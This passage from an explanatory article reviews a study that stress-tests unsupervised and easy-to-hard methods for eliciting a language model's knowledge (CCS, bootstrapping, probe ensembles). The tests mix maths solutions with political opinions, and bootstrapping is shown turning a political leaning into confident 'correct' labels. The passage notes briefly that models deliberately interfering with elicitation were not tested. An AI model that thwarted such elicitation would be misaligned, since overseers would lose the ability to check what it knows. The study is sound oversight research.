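The last challenge mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as a claim that the right to bear arms is fundamental to personal liberty. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and opinions something in between. Canavan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B and measured the *relative confidence* of the scores,

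$$\frac{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2},$$

where $G$ stands for the scores on mathematics, $P$ for those on politics, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ for their averages. Three invented cases show how it behaves:

| Scores | Var(G) | Var(P) | Difference between averages | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident on mathematics, undecided on politics | 9 | 1 | 0 | 90% |
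| Equally confident on both | 9 | 9 | 0 | 50% |
| Mainly separates mathematics from politics | 1 | 1 | 4 | 10% |

Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method stayed below 60%, including some that ranked the mathematical solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8. CCS mostly learned to tell mathematics from politics, as in the third case. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing two such different subjects is artificial. The mix also makes this mistake more likely.

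Bootstrapping ranked the mathematical solutions well but ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct. Labelling liberal answers as correct is a consistent rule, and each example labelled this way makes the next such label easier to predict. Repeated labelling therefore turned a political leaning into confident labels on questions that have no correct answer. A model fine-tuned on these labels would learn to present one side's opinions as facts.

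A supervised probe did well on this test, but it had been trained with a target of 0.5 for opinions. Its success shows that the activations contain enough information to distinguish the two kinds of question. A probe could meet that target just by recognising political text, so the result doesn't show that the model represents its own uncertainty.

### Ensembles and mixed methods

Canavan and colleagues had two ideas for improving on existing methods. A search for many features might find the right one even if the most salient feature is the wrong one, and labels from an easy task might help identify it. Their ensembles therefore combine 128 or 256 random probes or PCA directions.

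In the version without labels, each new probe gets a weight of +1 if it agrees with the ensemble on more than half of the training examples, and −1 otherwise. This stops probes with opposite orientations from cancelling out, but it also makes the ensemble follow the majority of its probes. If most of them partly track political leaning, the ensemble will too.

The other version weights each probe in proportion to $e^{(\mathrm{AUROC}-0.5)/0.1}$, where the AUROC is measured on the easy task. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one at chance, but if 127 other probes are at chance, it has only 30% of the total weight.

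The second version resembles Burns's plan to list a model's truth-like features and then choose among them, except that it uses labels to choose. It sometimes helped, and PCA ensembles were the only methods to put correctness ahead of political leaning on LIAR. But the version weighted by the easy task ranked the mathematical solutions poorly when political opinions were mixed in. Neither the ensembles nor the probe with a combined loss reliably overcame any of the three challenges. Relying on labels from an easy task also brings back ARC's problem of telling truth from human opinion.

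The study tests neither stronger forms of logical consistency nor models that deliberately interfere with elicitation. Canavan and colleagues are most concerned that a method could follow the wrong feature unnoticed, because people would have no correct labels to check it against on questions they can't answer.

When Shrivastava and colleagues announced these tests in January, one reader worried that developers would respond with the smallest fix that raised scores on the latest benchmark. Someone who was apparently one of the authors replied that they would be excited to use a technique wherever solving 90% of the problem helps, if it solved that much across realistic stress tests, including new ones built by other people, and didn't exploit differences between the tests and reality.
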